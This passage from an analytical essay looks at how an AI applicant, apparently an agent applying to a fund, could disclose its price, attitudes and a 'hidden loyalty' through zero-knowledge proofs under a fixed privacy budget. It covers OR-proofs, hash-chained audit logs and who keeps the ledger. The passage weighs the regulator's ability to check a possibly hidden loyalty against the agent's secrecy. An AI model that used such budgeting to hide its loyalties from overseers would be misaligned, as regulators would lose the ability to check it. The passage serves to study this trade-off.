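The applicant can make its disclosure budget last longer by controlling which statements it proves. For example, it can answer only a fixed set of questions. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, describes a working system in which software agents can prove only statements from a signed list. In his example, an agent proves that a client's order is at most $10 million without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. A separate team signs the list, so a hijacked agent can't replace a strict test with an easy one.

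A fixed menu of 20 yes-or-no questions can reveal at most 20 bits about a fixed state, no matter how many people or copies ask or answer them. The limit no longer holds if the menu keeps changing, because the members could again halve the price range with each new threshold.

Coarse thresholds lower the limit further. With only multiples of 64 on the price menu, it falls to 4 bits.

Repeating an exact proof about the same state reveals nothing new, and Yu and colleagues likewise count no further disclosure for a field that the planner has already seen. If the mind can change, each renewal reveals a little more, because it shows that the attitude still holds. If there is a 1% chance that the attitude has changed since last year, the annual answer conveys about 0.08 bits on average. When the attitude does change, regular renewals also show roughly when, just as a customer's weekly attempts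 to prove their age show roughly when their birthday is.

The applicant can also combine statements. If ten attitudes are as random as coin tosses, a proof that all of them are yes reveals every one, for a total of 10 bits. A proof that at least one is yes reveals only 0.0014 bits and raises the probability of a yes for any particular attitude from 50% to 50.05%.

Cryptographers can prove that at least one of two statements is true by using the fact that anyone who knows a challenge in advance can fake a Schnorr proof. The prover runs one proof for each statement, and the verifier sends a single challenge, which the prover may split into two parts that add up to it. The prover chooses one part beforehand and uses it to fake a proof of the statement it can't prove. The verifier's challenge then determines the other part, so the prover needs a real proof of the other statement. The verifier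 can't tell which proof is fake. Gopalakrishna's simpler engine uses this method to show that each hidden digit is either 0 or 1.

A combined statement can still reveal a lot if it is false. An applicant that can't prove that at least one of the ten attitudes is yes reveals that all ten are no. Failing to prove that all ten are yes reveals very little, so the fund's members could combine 20 requirements into one pass-or-fail test. An applicant that failed would not reveal which requirements it had missed, though one that passed would reveal that it met all 20.

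Vague statements can also combine into a precise one. If the applicant proves "A or B" and later "A or not B", A must be true. For two random attitudes, the proofs convey 0.415 and 0.585 bits, which add up to the one bit needed to reveal A. The ledger has to record the statements, because a running total of bits would not show which attitude the proofs had revealed.

### Who keeps the ledger

Existing systems often leave combined leakage for someone else to handle. In *BlindStep*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a protocol that lets two agents combine private evidence, and proved what a single run reveals. They note that runs on related data can reveal more together. If earlier outputs influence later runs, they make the surrounding application responsible for the combined leakage.

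If the applicant keeps its own ledger, anyone who restores it from a snapshot also restores an old balance. The applicant could also falsely claim that the budget is empty. Questioners want more answers, so they have an incentive to overstate how much of the budget is left. An independent keeper is probably the best choice, but it would know every question anyone had asked the applicant.

Gopalakrishna's system has a central gateway that adds each proof to a log. Every entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The chain wouldn't reveal that somebody had replaced the whole log with an earlier copy, unless someone else had kept the latest hash. Each questioner could save that hash after every proof.

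The log contains no private values, but Gopalakrishna warns that it can still matter who asked which question and when. In his example, a burst of checks on order sizes reveals trading activity. In the applicant's case, a rush of questions about arms makers might reveal that the fund's members were planning an investment.

In *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation*, Hsu, Roth and Ullman (2012) designed databases that also protect the analysts' privacy. The answers to one analyst hardly depend on what the others ask, even if the others collude or open several accounts. A shared balance that everyone can see doesn't give this protection, because a sudden drop reveals that somebody has been asking questions. But simulatable refusal requires a log that questioners can check. Giving each questioner a reserved share and a log of its own questions would meet both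 requirements, but it would make everyone's answers less accurate.

A shared budget also lets one questioner use up what the others need, perhaps under many false names. Tholoniat and colleagues limit this in browsers by tying use of the budget to a user's real actions, such as visits and purchases, so an attacker gains little by inventing a thousand websites. The applicant has no equivalent of these actions, but it could require each questioner to show a stake in the fund.

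### What the applicant could afford

The table gives one possible budget for the applicant and all its copies. The limits are illustrative, and applying them to a mind extends the work on databases and browsers.

| Content | Limit | What it permits | When a new allowance starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | at most a 1 in 64 chance of guessing it | any questions about thresholds that are multiples of 64 | when the old range no longer predicts the price |
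| 1,000 attitudes | ε of 0.1 for any one, so 1 for any ten | one overall total, with a typical error of about 14 | only for attitudes that have really changed |
| Hidden loyalty | all or nothing | one exact answer to the regulator, or none to anyone | never |
| Passing mood | ε of 1 each week | one yes-or-no answer a week, right 73% of the time | each week |

The limit on attitudes is so strict that the applicant could release only one figure and would have to give that same figure to everybody, possibly for decades. A looser limit would allow more answers but give less protection to clusters of related attitudes. No limit would both satisfy the regulator and keep the loyalty secret.

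A strict budget can also hurt an honest mind. Suppose that after five years a newspaper accuses the applicant of favouring arms makers. Exact proofs about a few of its lending attitudes would clear its name, but it has already used up its budget for them. If it makes an exception, people will take its next refusal as a sign of guilt. It could keep a reserve to defend itself and publish the rule for using it. But then anyone who wanted to learn more about the applicant could make a false accusation, and it would have to use the reserve or leave the charge unanswered.
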